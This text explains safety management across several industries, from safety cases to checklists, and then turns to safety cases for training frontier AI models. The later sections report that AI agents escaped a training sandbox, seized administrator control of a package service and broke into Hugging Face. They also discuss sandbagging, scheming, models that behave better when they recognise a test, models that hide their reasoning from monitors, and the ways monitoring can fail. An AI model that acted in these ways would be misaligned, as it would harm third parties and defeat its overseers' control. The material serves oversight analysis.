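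A document in the files of the Alaska Legislature defends the approval, arguing that everyone who reviewed the plan knew that even a 4,000-barrel spill in ideal conditions would put oil on the shore, and that a catastrophic one would do much more damage. If so, the reviewers understood what a spill would do but still approved a response that depended on equipment nobody had. Some people in Alaska disputed Clarke's account for a different reason, saying that the plan was sound but the companies were too slow. They may be right, since the water was calm for two days, though Clarke doubts that any barrier could have held so much oil.

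Local fishermen carried out part of the spill response without a plan. Under Alyeska's scenario for a small spill, crews would protect the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay within six hours. For several days after the grounding, no major organisation acted to protect it. The fishermen pooled their money, bought barriers from as far away as Japan and Europe, and protected the bay themselves.

Clarke's term can be too easy to apply after a disaster, because a plan that fails is not necessarily a fantasy. Grist (2010) reports that Clarke uses the term for most corporate contingency plans, though he can hardly have checked most of them against events. The better test is whether the people who wrote the plan had any reason to think it would work under bad conditions. Alyeska's trials of its plan on paper covered only good conditions.

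### Reviews that cannot change anyone's mind

Alyeska's plan reassured people but gave them no information about the danger, and reviews and tests can do the same. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for activities that give people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they reveal about real problems. To identify it, they look for a specific activity that people expected to provide new information but that left the decision-makers' beliefs unchanged.

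Suppose 1,000 systems are waiting for approval, and 100 of them are unsafe. A careful review catches 90 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly fails 10 per cent of the safe ones. A weak review catches 10 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly fails 2 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Careful review | Weak review |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that fail | 90 | 10 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 10 | 90 |
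| Safe systems that fail | 90 | 18 |
| Safe systems that pass | 810 | 882 |
| Chance that a system which passed is unsafe | 10 / 820 = 1.2% | 90 / 972 = 9.3% |

Before any review, the chance that a system was unsafe was 10 per cent. A pass from the careful review lowers this to 1.2 per cent, but a pass from the weak one lowers it only to 9.3 per cent, so the manager learns almost nothing from it. Both reviews produce a signed report marked "pass", and a manager who reads only that will feel equally reassured by either.

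The weak review also delays fewer projects and causes fewer arguments, because it fails 28 systems in 1,000 while the stronger review fails 180. A company that chooses reviewers who are easy to work with may end up with weak reviews without anyone intending it.

Repeating a careful review until the system passes can also make the review weaker. Suppose people run it up to three times, stopping at the first pass, and the attempts are independent. An unsafe system then passes 27 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, and the chance that an approved system is unsafe rises from 1.2 to 2.9 per cent.

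Rae and Alexander describe a similar case on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, the crew were preparing to close off a well for BP and had to check that the cement at the bottom was holding back the oil and gas. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe three times. It should have stayed low, but it rose each time. The crew decided that the surrounding fluid was squeezing the pipe, an effect nobody had known of before, and tested a smaller pipe instead. The pressure there stayed low, so they accepted the cement as sound, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out, killing 11 people.

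Another of their cases is the Boeing 787's battery. Its maker drove a nail through a cell in one documented test and concluded that a short circuit would not spread. The company that designed the power subsystem used that conclusion, Boeing reviewed the subsystem, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's analysis. The assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours, but two batteries failed within the first 52,000 flight hours. The later reviews added little because each started from the one before. If a system passed the careful review in the table twice, independently, the chance that it was unsafe would fall to about 0.14 per cent, but it would stay at 1.2 per cent if the second reviewer only accepted the first one's figures.

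A safety activity can even make an organization lose track of risks it knew about. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, and industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants. Each group thought the other was the expert on the risks, and the finished list left out training and workplace safety. Four installers died, two of them by electrocution while fixing foil with metal staples.

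Rae and Alexander chose four disasters, so they can't say how common blindness is in projects that end well. They also had to infer people's beliefs from records, and they assumed that everyone acted reasonably on those beliefs. They call their account of the causes a set of cautious hypotheses. The calculation doesn't depend on any of this, though, because a review that almost never fails an unsafe system is uninformative whether or not an accident follows.

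### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Evidence is scarce about other safety procedures as well as safety cases. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) complain that their field lacks an empirical basis for preferring any way of managing safety over any other. Surgery is a partial exception because operations are common and complications are frequent enough to count.

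The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to check items such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics and the sponge count. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Among about 7,700 patients, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

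Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) covered more than 200,000 operations in 101 hospitals, during the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after, a difference that chance could explain. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

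The studies leave open the possibility that the checklist worked in both places. In Ontario the statistical range ran from about a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase, which rules out anything like the halving in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller benefit that would save many lives across a province. Ontario's patients were also less likely to die to begin with. In the earlier study, deaths fell less in the richer hospitals, from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, and that fall could also be due to chance.

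The eight hospitals may have improved for other reasons, since they had no comparison group and their staff knew that researchers were watching. A later trial in two Norwegian hospitals partly addressed this by introducing the checklist to different departments in random order. Haugen and colleagues (2015) report that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, which is strong evidence that the checklist has some effect. Deaths also fell, but that drop could have been due to chance.

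The remaining explanation is that hospitals adopted the checklist differently. In the eight hospitals, local teams introduced it with training and support. Ontario's hospitals had to report compliance, and staff can record a check without making it. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100 per cent compliance with the checks before the first cut. No team completed all 13 checks, and the average was 4. Nobody has shown that Ontario's teams skipped as many, but the children's hospital could not have discovered the skipped checks from its own records.

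### When people trade safety for speed

Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) ran the best-known test of risk compensation, which is when people take more risks because they feel protected. They followed a fleet of Munich taxis for three years. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during an emergency stop, and the others were otherwise identical. The fleet had 747 accidents, and the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant.

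Observers also rode as passengers to study how people drove. The drivers did not know they were part of a study. Drivers with anti-lock brakes turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic. They seem to have responded to the added safety by driving faster or less carefully.

Results from one fleet of professional drivers, who earn more if they hurry, are not a good guide to how everyone drives. Kahane and Dang (2009), in a long-term study for the American road safety agency, found that anti-lock brakes reduced a car's involvement in crashes of all kinds by about 6 per cent but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. One possible reason is that drivers compensated for better brakes by taking more risks, but the study did not measure this. There is less sign of compensation with seat belts. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that higher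 seat-belt use reduced road deaths in America, with no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. The difference may be partly because drivers notice better brakes every time they stop, whereas a seat belt does little until a crash.

In the petrol tank example, the benefit of the automatic trip depends on how the operator compensates for it. Without the trip, the earlier figures give a risk of 500 fatal fires in a million years. With the trip and an operator as careful as before, the risk falls to 5. If the operator trusts the trip so much that he and the alarm fail half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the risk is 25, which is five times what the depot calculated but still a twentieth of the risk without the trip.

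If operators stop watching altogether and let the trip end every delivery, the tank overflows on the next delivery after each trip failure, which happens 0.02 times a year. With the same chances of ignition and of someone being present, the risk is 1,000 in a million a year, twice as high as with no trip. The depot can't rule this out by testing the trip, because the trip still works as well as it ever did, so it has to look at how people fill the tank.

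### Fukushima and the safety myth

Public confidence can also stop a company from adding safeguards. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and knocked out nearly all its electricity. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The station's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres, although its engineers had calculated in 2008 that one of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site. Managers asked an outside engineering society to study the matter further and did not build new defences in the meantime.

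The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. Inquiries also blamed what many Japanese people call the safety myth. For decades, officials and power companies had assured people living near nuclear plants that a severe accident would not happen.

Assuring people that the plants were completely safe made it awkward to improve them, because spending money on more safety seemed unnecessary and looked like an admission that the assurance was false. In its reform policy of October 2012, TEPCO said its staff had feared that new measures against severe accidents would make neighbours doubt the existing plants, help people who were suing the company, and lead to demands that reactors stay shut until the work was finished.

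The same reasoning affected emergency drills. Niigata prefecture has a large nuclear plant and had a serious earthquake in 2007. In 2010 it planned a drill for an earthquake and a nuclear accident together, but the nuclear regulator advised that this would cause unnecessary anxiety, so the prefecture practised for a nuclear accident in heavy snow instead (Funabashi and Kitazawa, 2012, *Fukushima in review*). A few months later, an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at Fukushima.

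TEPCO wrote its admission when it badly needed to show that it had changed. The safety myth was also not its only reason for waiting, since a sea wall is expensive and experts disagreed about the forecast behind the 15.7-metre figure. Japanese courts later acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, largely because the judges did not think the forecast was reliable enough to require a shutdown. Still, the regulator's advice on the drill had little to do with cost, since the prefecture held an exercise anyway, and the regulator gave it before anyone needed an excuse.

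The British standard of tolerable risk partly avoids this problem. If a depot's managers have told neighbours that they accept a small risk of fire, they can fit a better valve next year without contradicting themselves. Managers who have promised that a fire is impossible may find reasons not to fit the valve, because doing so would suggest the promise was wrong.

### What paperwork does well

A depot with no documents would be dangerous too. Crews change every eight hours, and the night shift needs to know which valves the day shift took apart. On Piper Alpha, people died partly because two permits for the same pump did not refer to each other. The operators needed better paperwork, and having less of it would not have prevented the deaths. The managers at Buncefield also needed better paperwork, since their supervisors logged only some of the gauge's failures.

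Clarke also grants that spill plans help agencies agree in advance who does what, and he calls parts of Alaska's plans fine models. Rae and Provan would add that a company has to satisfy its regulator and its insurer before it can do anything else. These are good reasons to keep a document even if no one can link it to a prevented injury.

The need to coordinate work and preserve knowledge justifies only documents that people use. A permit coordinates work because the next operator reads it before starting the pump. A fault log preserves knowledge if somebody adds up the faults. In the Australian insulation programme, officials reduced a discussion that included the New Zealand deaths to short entries about training, so the record omitted the warning. If nobody reads a form after its author signs it, coordination can't be the reason for keeping it.

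### Tests for a manager

A manager can start by picking one procedure and asking the people who carry it out what would change at the tank if they stopped. If they answer that the inspector would complain, the procedure is demonstrated safety work, which the depot may need but should make as short as the inspector will accept. The Safety of Work, Rae and Provan's podcast, suggests looking at contribution, confidence and consensus: whether the activity contributes to safety, how confident people are that it does, and whether they agree. If the crew and the office disagree, the manager has a good reason to go and watch the procedure being carried out.

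The children's hospital example shows why the depot should observe some checks unannounced instead of relying on the records. It should also compare how operators behave before and after it fits a new safeguard. If they used to stop deliveries when the tank was 90 per cent full and now stop at 97, they have given up some of the protection the safeguard added.

If a safety activity seems useless, the manager can suspend it for half the crews, chosen at random, and compare how often the two groups have frequent problems, such as small spills or valves left in the wrong position. This won't work for rare disasters, and nobody should try it on the only protection against a fatal fire. For most forms, a few months of this test would give the company better evidence than it has now.

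The record of past results can expose a weak review. If a tenth of systems are unsafe, the careful review in the table passes 82 per cent of the systems it examines, so it has about a 2 per cent chance of passing 20 in a row. The weak review would do so more than half the time. The company's systems might be unusually safe, but even if all 20 were safe, the careful review would pass every one only 12 per cent of the time. After a run like that, the manager should test the reviewers with planted faults.

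The last test is to ask which finding would stop the project. Somebody should write down the answer before the review begins, along with the name of the person who would stop it. On the Deepwater Horizon, the rule could have been that any rise in pressure meant the cement had failed, and that nobody on the rig could choose a different test without approval from an engineer ashore. In the Australian programme, officials treated the starting date of 1 July 2009 as fixed from the outset, so probably no finding from the risk workshops would have moved it. If a manager can't name such a finding, or knows that the project would go ahead anyway, the company should not count the review as a safeguard.

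## Prepare a safety case for training an AI model

A petrol tank changes little from year to year, so a depot can base its safety case on equipment that people can inspect. A frontier model changes throughout training, which is meant to make it more capable. Its developer has to argue that the next stretch of training is acceptably safe before anyone knows exactly what it will produce.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

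Researchers began to work out safety cases for frontier models in 2024. Clymer and colleagues took the idea from the review of six British industries by Sujan and colleagues. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) then described what such a case might contain. Both papers dealt mainly with the decision to release a finished model. Buhl and colleagues wanted reviewers to presume a model unsafe until its developer convinces them otherwise.

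A developer preparing a safety case for training an AI model can make three main kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model could not cause the harm in question even if it tried. In a containment argument, the developer accepts that the model may be able to cause the harm but argues that safeguards would stop it. In a trust argument, the developer argues that the model would not cause the harm, even though it could and might get the chance.

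Trust is the hardest of these to support, because a model may behave well only when it expects somebody to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. That is a large improvement, but if a rate of 1 per cent held in a training run with a million attempts at tasks, 10,000 attempts would still involve scheming.

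### An inability argument from claim to test result

Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument for a model that anyone can use online. They treat the risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer asks experts which capabilities a model would need to cause such an event, sets a limit for each one, and tests whether the model stays below it.

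The example below uses the same structure for a training run and a single danger, a severe cyberattack. The figures are invented.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Another month of this training run does not create an unacceptable risk of a severe cyberattack by the model |
| Scope | This model, with the tools and access it has in the run |
| Argument | Such an attack takes skills that the model lacks |
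| Limit | Experts judge that a model could not carry out the attack if it completes fewer than 20 per cent of a set of difficult security exercises |
| Test result | The model completes 2 of 40 exercises, or 5 per cent |
| Expiry | The developer repeats the exercises after a month |

With only 40 exercises, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the model's true success rate is below about 15 per cent. That is still under the limit, but it affects when the safety case should expire. If the rate doubles every four months, a model that starts at 5 per cent reaches the limit after eight months, while one that starts at 15 per cent reaches it in about seven weeks. A developer who relied on the measured 5 per cent could therefore keep using the case for months after it had stopped being true.

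The testers may also fail to discover everything the model can do. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of the company's rules, warned that no small team can find everything that users across the internet will get a model to do after its release. Buhl and colleagues therefore add an allowance for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once the allowance is used up, the developer must write a new case. A harder problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If a model could do this without anyone noticing, a low score would be poor evidence that it lacked the ability being tested.

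The limit of 20 per cent also needs a defence. Buhl and colleagues stress that a developer must explain why a model below the limit is safe enough, as well as show that it followed its own policy. In this example, the explanation rests entirely on the experts' judgement.

No set of exercises could show a risk as low as 1 in 10 million. In the earlier example based on Ord and colleagues' formula, the possibility of a flawed argument added 10 in a million a year to the risk, a hundred times the limit in the sketch. Buhl and colleagues say they offer the sketch only to illustrate the form of a case and do not claim it would be good enough for a real model.

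### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for dangerous capabilities. A model is High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A developer can therefore use an inability argument to justify training without those safeguards only if it can show that the model is below Critical.

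In February 2026, OpenAI treated a new model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, it determined that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September. As a new model, Astra needed its own safety case anyway, but anyone who had expected to reuse February's argument for it would have had about half a year to prepare another.

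The burden of proof is on the developer, so an inability argument fails as soon as the developer can no longer rule out the capability, even if it has not seen the model carry out an attack. Once OpenAI could no longer rule out the capability in Astra, the case for training the model had to rest on containment and trust.

OpenAI wasn't fully ready for the change. It extended close monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools, which added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of that work. In mid-August, many Astra jobs were still waiting for more secure environments. A developer can avoid some of this delay by starting the next argument early, for example when a model reaches half the limit on the security exercises.

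### OpenAI's guidelines for a training run

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The guidelines cover only that kind of training and not later use inside the company or by customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

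**Training environments.** The first safeguard is the choice of tasks and scoring. A model that gets high scores by cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. OpenAI recommends that both AI agents and people check the tasks for ways to cheat, and that developers adjust the scoring to penalise a model that exploits one. This follows Kletz's preference for removing a hazard over guarding against it.

**Alignment measurement.** Alignment here means how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI wants developers to measure it during the run, including under the worst conditions they can devise, and to track how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5 per cent of the rest. It misbehaves in 1 per cent of all tests, but in 5 per cent of ordinary use. Developers following the guidelines therefore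 set a limit on test recognition and can't continue the run above it.

Many models write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI advises developers to hide this reasoning from the automated graders that score the model. If the graders could penalize a stated plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without stating the plan.

Even careful tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for very long tasks saw kinds of failure that tests before its internal release had not revealed. The company suspended access, built new tests from those failures, and later restored limited access. The early, monitored use worked as a further test, but only because the failures were mild enough to learn from.

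To test containment, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with saved versions of the model from the training run, and fix the gaps they find. They should do the same for every service the model can reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. The Indian Express also mentions a recommendation to keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. Otherwise, an agent that escaped might change the evidence investigators need.

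OpenAI wants live monitoring that misses very few harmful actions, which means accepting many false alarms. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day and ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten real ones, more than anyone could investigate properly.

OpenAI uses automated investigators to sort the alerts first. If these dismissed 98 per cent of the false alarms but also 10 per cent of the real ones, people would receive a manageable number of alerts, about 29 a day. The whole chain would then catch about 86 per cent of harmful actions, so a safety case that quoted 95 per cent would be wrong, just as a depot would be wrong to count an alarm without its operator.

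**Written dissent.** Before the run, someone outside the training team writes down the case against it. One way to do this is a pre-mortem, in which the writer imagines the run has gone badly and explains why. An ordinary safety case also involves a search for defeaters, but here one named person has to produce them.

Putting objections in writing is not enough. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives ignored them, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. The guideline would have helped if it had forced someone to answer those emails before the tests went ahead.

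People also have to feel safe writing a dissent. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle why OpenAI dismissed them, but the effect on dissent depends on what the remaining staff believe, which a company could find out with an anonymous survey.

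**Individual vetoes.** Several senior leaders review the safety case, and any one of them can block the run. They include the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This is stricter than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the company's leadership may reject an internal safety group's recommendations.

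Suppose each of three leaders can veto a training run, and each would stop 70 per cent of unsafe runs and 10 per cent of safe ones. If they judged independently, only 2.7 per cent of unsafe runs would go ahead, but 27 per cent of safe ones would be blocked. But all three read a document from the same training team, so they may all miss a danger that the document leaves out. Each leader could reduce this problem by checking some of the original test results and deciding before hearing from the others. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the vetoes do not all belong to one level of management.

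Performance reviews for the leaders responsible for a run cover its safety case and any incidents. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it may also give them a reason to classify an incident as minor. Texas City's bonus scheme shows the risk of such incentives, because it included the injury rate, which managers can improve without reducing the danger.

With automatic pauses, a training run stops if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. The default is then the safe state, as with the Gothenburg railway signals. However, a tired engineer can acknowledge an alert without understanding it. OpenAI's August rule was stricter because it expected staff to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A developer could use both rules.

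After a pause, the developer has to find out where the model's output went. A misaligned model can spread its faults to other models if it wrote their training data or graded their work. Under the guidelines, developers should track such uses so that they can undo the effects. Under the same guidelines, they should also give a full account of the remaining risks and investigate every misalignment incident, with public disclosure afterwards.

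### Four layers from training to release

In November, OpenAI described how it protects a model after training as well. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI relies on different layers at each stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
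|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed systems, with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Use by staff | More of the internet, workplace messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| Public release | In some products, the user's own computer | Alignment and system-level controls |

The details of the middle stage come from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The order makes sense because a developer knows least about a model's alignment while training is still changing it. But each move to the next stage removes some containment, so the model has to behave better to compensate. If the sandbox lets through 1 harmful action in 100 and the monitor independently misses 1 in 20, then 1 in 2,000 gets past both. Without the sandbox, the model would have to attempt harmful actions 100 times less often to keep the risk the same.

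The evidence for that improvement comes mostly from the sandbox. Testing a model without an internet connection can't show what it would do with one, so the strict containment that makes training safer also makes the tests less like later use. The review between stages has to address this gap. A short, closely monitored period of limited access would probably provide better evidence than more sandbox tests.

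OpenAI also has a central system for stopping research work. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and a monitoring model can give the order itself. If the stop system fails, it blocks all frontier research models until it works again. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. Under the August rules, staff might take up to an hour to decide on a pause after the first sign of trouble, so in a doubtful case most of the delay comes from people.

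Monitoring is important at every stage, so its weaknesses can cause failures at all of them. The dismissed researchers' letter mentions that the reasoning of Astra-class models has become harder to monitor. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays reports from unnamed sources that some internal models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations. If so, the developer can't assume that a monitor's earlier success rate holds for a new model. It has to measure the rate again, using test cases known to contain harmful actions.

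### Risk reports and capability levels at other developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that each report covers the company's overall risk, including threats, evidence, safeguards and a review of past decisions. Senior executives, the board and a trust that helps govern the company can also veto large advances in capability at certain points.

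A risk report does not have to conclude that anything is safe, so its writer is freer to give bad news than the writer of a safety case, who needs a particular conclusion. Anthropic aims to state the full risk from its models, even if competitors' models make the extra risk small. But a training run can start and finish between two risk reports, whereas OpenAI's guidelines require documentation for each run. Risk reports and safety cases would work well together.

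Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and Mowshowitz reads it as a plan rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic promises only to work towards regular outside review of the reports. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, questioned the methods of one report but agreed that the risk was low. Even if that conclusion was correct, the same methods may not produce a correct one next year.

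Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also includes safety cases in its framework and uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Feakins and colleagues compare these, and Anthropic's similar levels, with the safety integrity levels (SILs) that engineers use for automatic trips. The comparison is limited. A SIL 2 rating, which is based on an industry standard, specifies how often a trip may fail. Companies choose their capability levels voluntarily, and these describe how dangerous a model has become, so somebody still has to decide how reliable the safeguards for each level must be.

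### Criticisms of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the York paper on the lack of evidence for safety cases, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aviation, they say, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. AI developers have mostly made their safety cases at the end, by testing a finished model and arguing that they found nothing too dangerous. By then the model is hard to change, and the same problem leads to apologetic safety cases.

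OpenAI's guidelines partly address this, because tasks and scoring are design decisions that the developer can still change. But the guidelines begin at the reinforcement-learning stage, after the developer has chosen the model's basic design and most of its data. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case by stages, since a decision at one stage affects the risk at the next. Their example runs from a model's development to monitoring after release. It is only an illustration, covering two dangers, and they don't show that a developer who used it would build a safer model.

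A developer can check whether this criticism applies to it by listing what it changed because somebody was writing a safety case. The owners of the North Sea platform that Wilkinson described could point to £6 million of work on their pipes. If a developer can't name one training task, scoring rule or access right that it changed for this reason, its safety cases probably just justify decisions it has already made.

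Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the chance of harm by its severity, but Feakins and colleagues also point out that if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a tiny chance of it is an infinite risk. They suggest the British test of reducing risk to as low as is reasonably practicable. That does not really solve the problem, because no finite cost is out of proportion to an infinite risk. A regulator would first have to set a highest tolerable probability, as HSE does for large accidents, and apply the test only below it.

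Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His objection is similar to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This is true of a good one, but Greenblatt's point is about what people will do under pressure to finish. OpenAI's written dissent is a more practical answer, because it pays somebody to argue the other side. Nobody seems to have measured whether the evidence-gathering or the pressure has the larger effect. To test this, a developer could give two teams the same test results, with some serious problems hidden in them, ask one to write a safety case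 and the other to estimate the risk, and compare how many problems each team finds.

Mowshowitz worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern" in the guidelines' treatment of remaining risks. If a developer lists and addresses each risk, the case may look complete despite an unlisted danger. Hawkins's insulin pump had the same weakness, but a capable model makes the problem worse because it can search for what the list missed. Developers can't avoid lists altogether, but they can put more effort into safeguards that don't depend on predicting the model's method, such as training without an internet connection.

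Mowshowitz also wants developers to count an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. Suppose a sandbox blocks 99 of 100 attempts to escape. A developer who counts only escapes records one incident, or perhaps none in a lucky month. Counting attempts gives a much earlier warning, as does logging every time the petrol tank reached its trip level. He doubts that even the full guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but he thinks they would be far better than current practice.

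OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because new behaviour can emerge with each increase in capability. The admission leaves open how much rigour is enough to let a run continue. Less than two months later, The Insider reported that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

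OpenAI may have improved its methods quickly, or it may now use the term "safety case" for a much simpler document. If a company ran 500 such tasks a week, reviewing each case for ten minutes would take 83 hours, the full-time work of about two people, and ten minutes is not long enough to check an argument. Short standard cases are reasonable for low-risk tasks, provided the company doesn't cite their approval as evidence that it reviewed the dangerous tasks carefully.

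### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can read the developers' published rules and notice when they change, and people with access to a released model can test some of its abilities and refusals. But a training case concerns a model that outsiders can't use, in an environment they can't see. They can't tell how many alerts went unanswered, what was in the dissent, whether anyone used a veto, or whether the stop system really takes 35 seconds.

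The law does not fill much of this gap. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet American and European rules, and it applies to models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organisations examine parts of its training and safeguards, so there may soon be independent evidence for some of these claims.

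On 30 November OpenAI proposed requiring every developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before its models pass each successive capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words.

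A shared number would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient threshold for itself, but perplexity has serious limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Reinforcement learning can improve that kind of reasoning, so a model might become much more dangerous during the stage the September guidelines cover without crossing a perplexity threshold, though OpenAI would also use other tests. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can reproduce them.

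## Check an AI developer's safeguards against incidents and outside assessment

Outsiders can learn how good an AI developer's safeguards are by studying an incident in which a model got past them, or by examining the company's work with its permission. OpenAI has recently given them some chance to do both. In July 2026, agents it was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In November, it agreed to let four outside organisations examine parts of its work.

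### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent needed files it couldn't reach for a task. It tried to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, and failed. Four days later, another agent left a message on the service asking for a missing file, and others soon found the message and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

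The next warnings came during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a run in which agents were exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had taken administrator control of the package service the day before the alert, but OpenAI discovered this only after the service crashed late on 4 July. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

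From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face cut them off and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents on 20 July, after another alert the day before.

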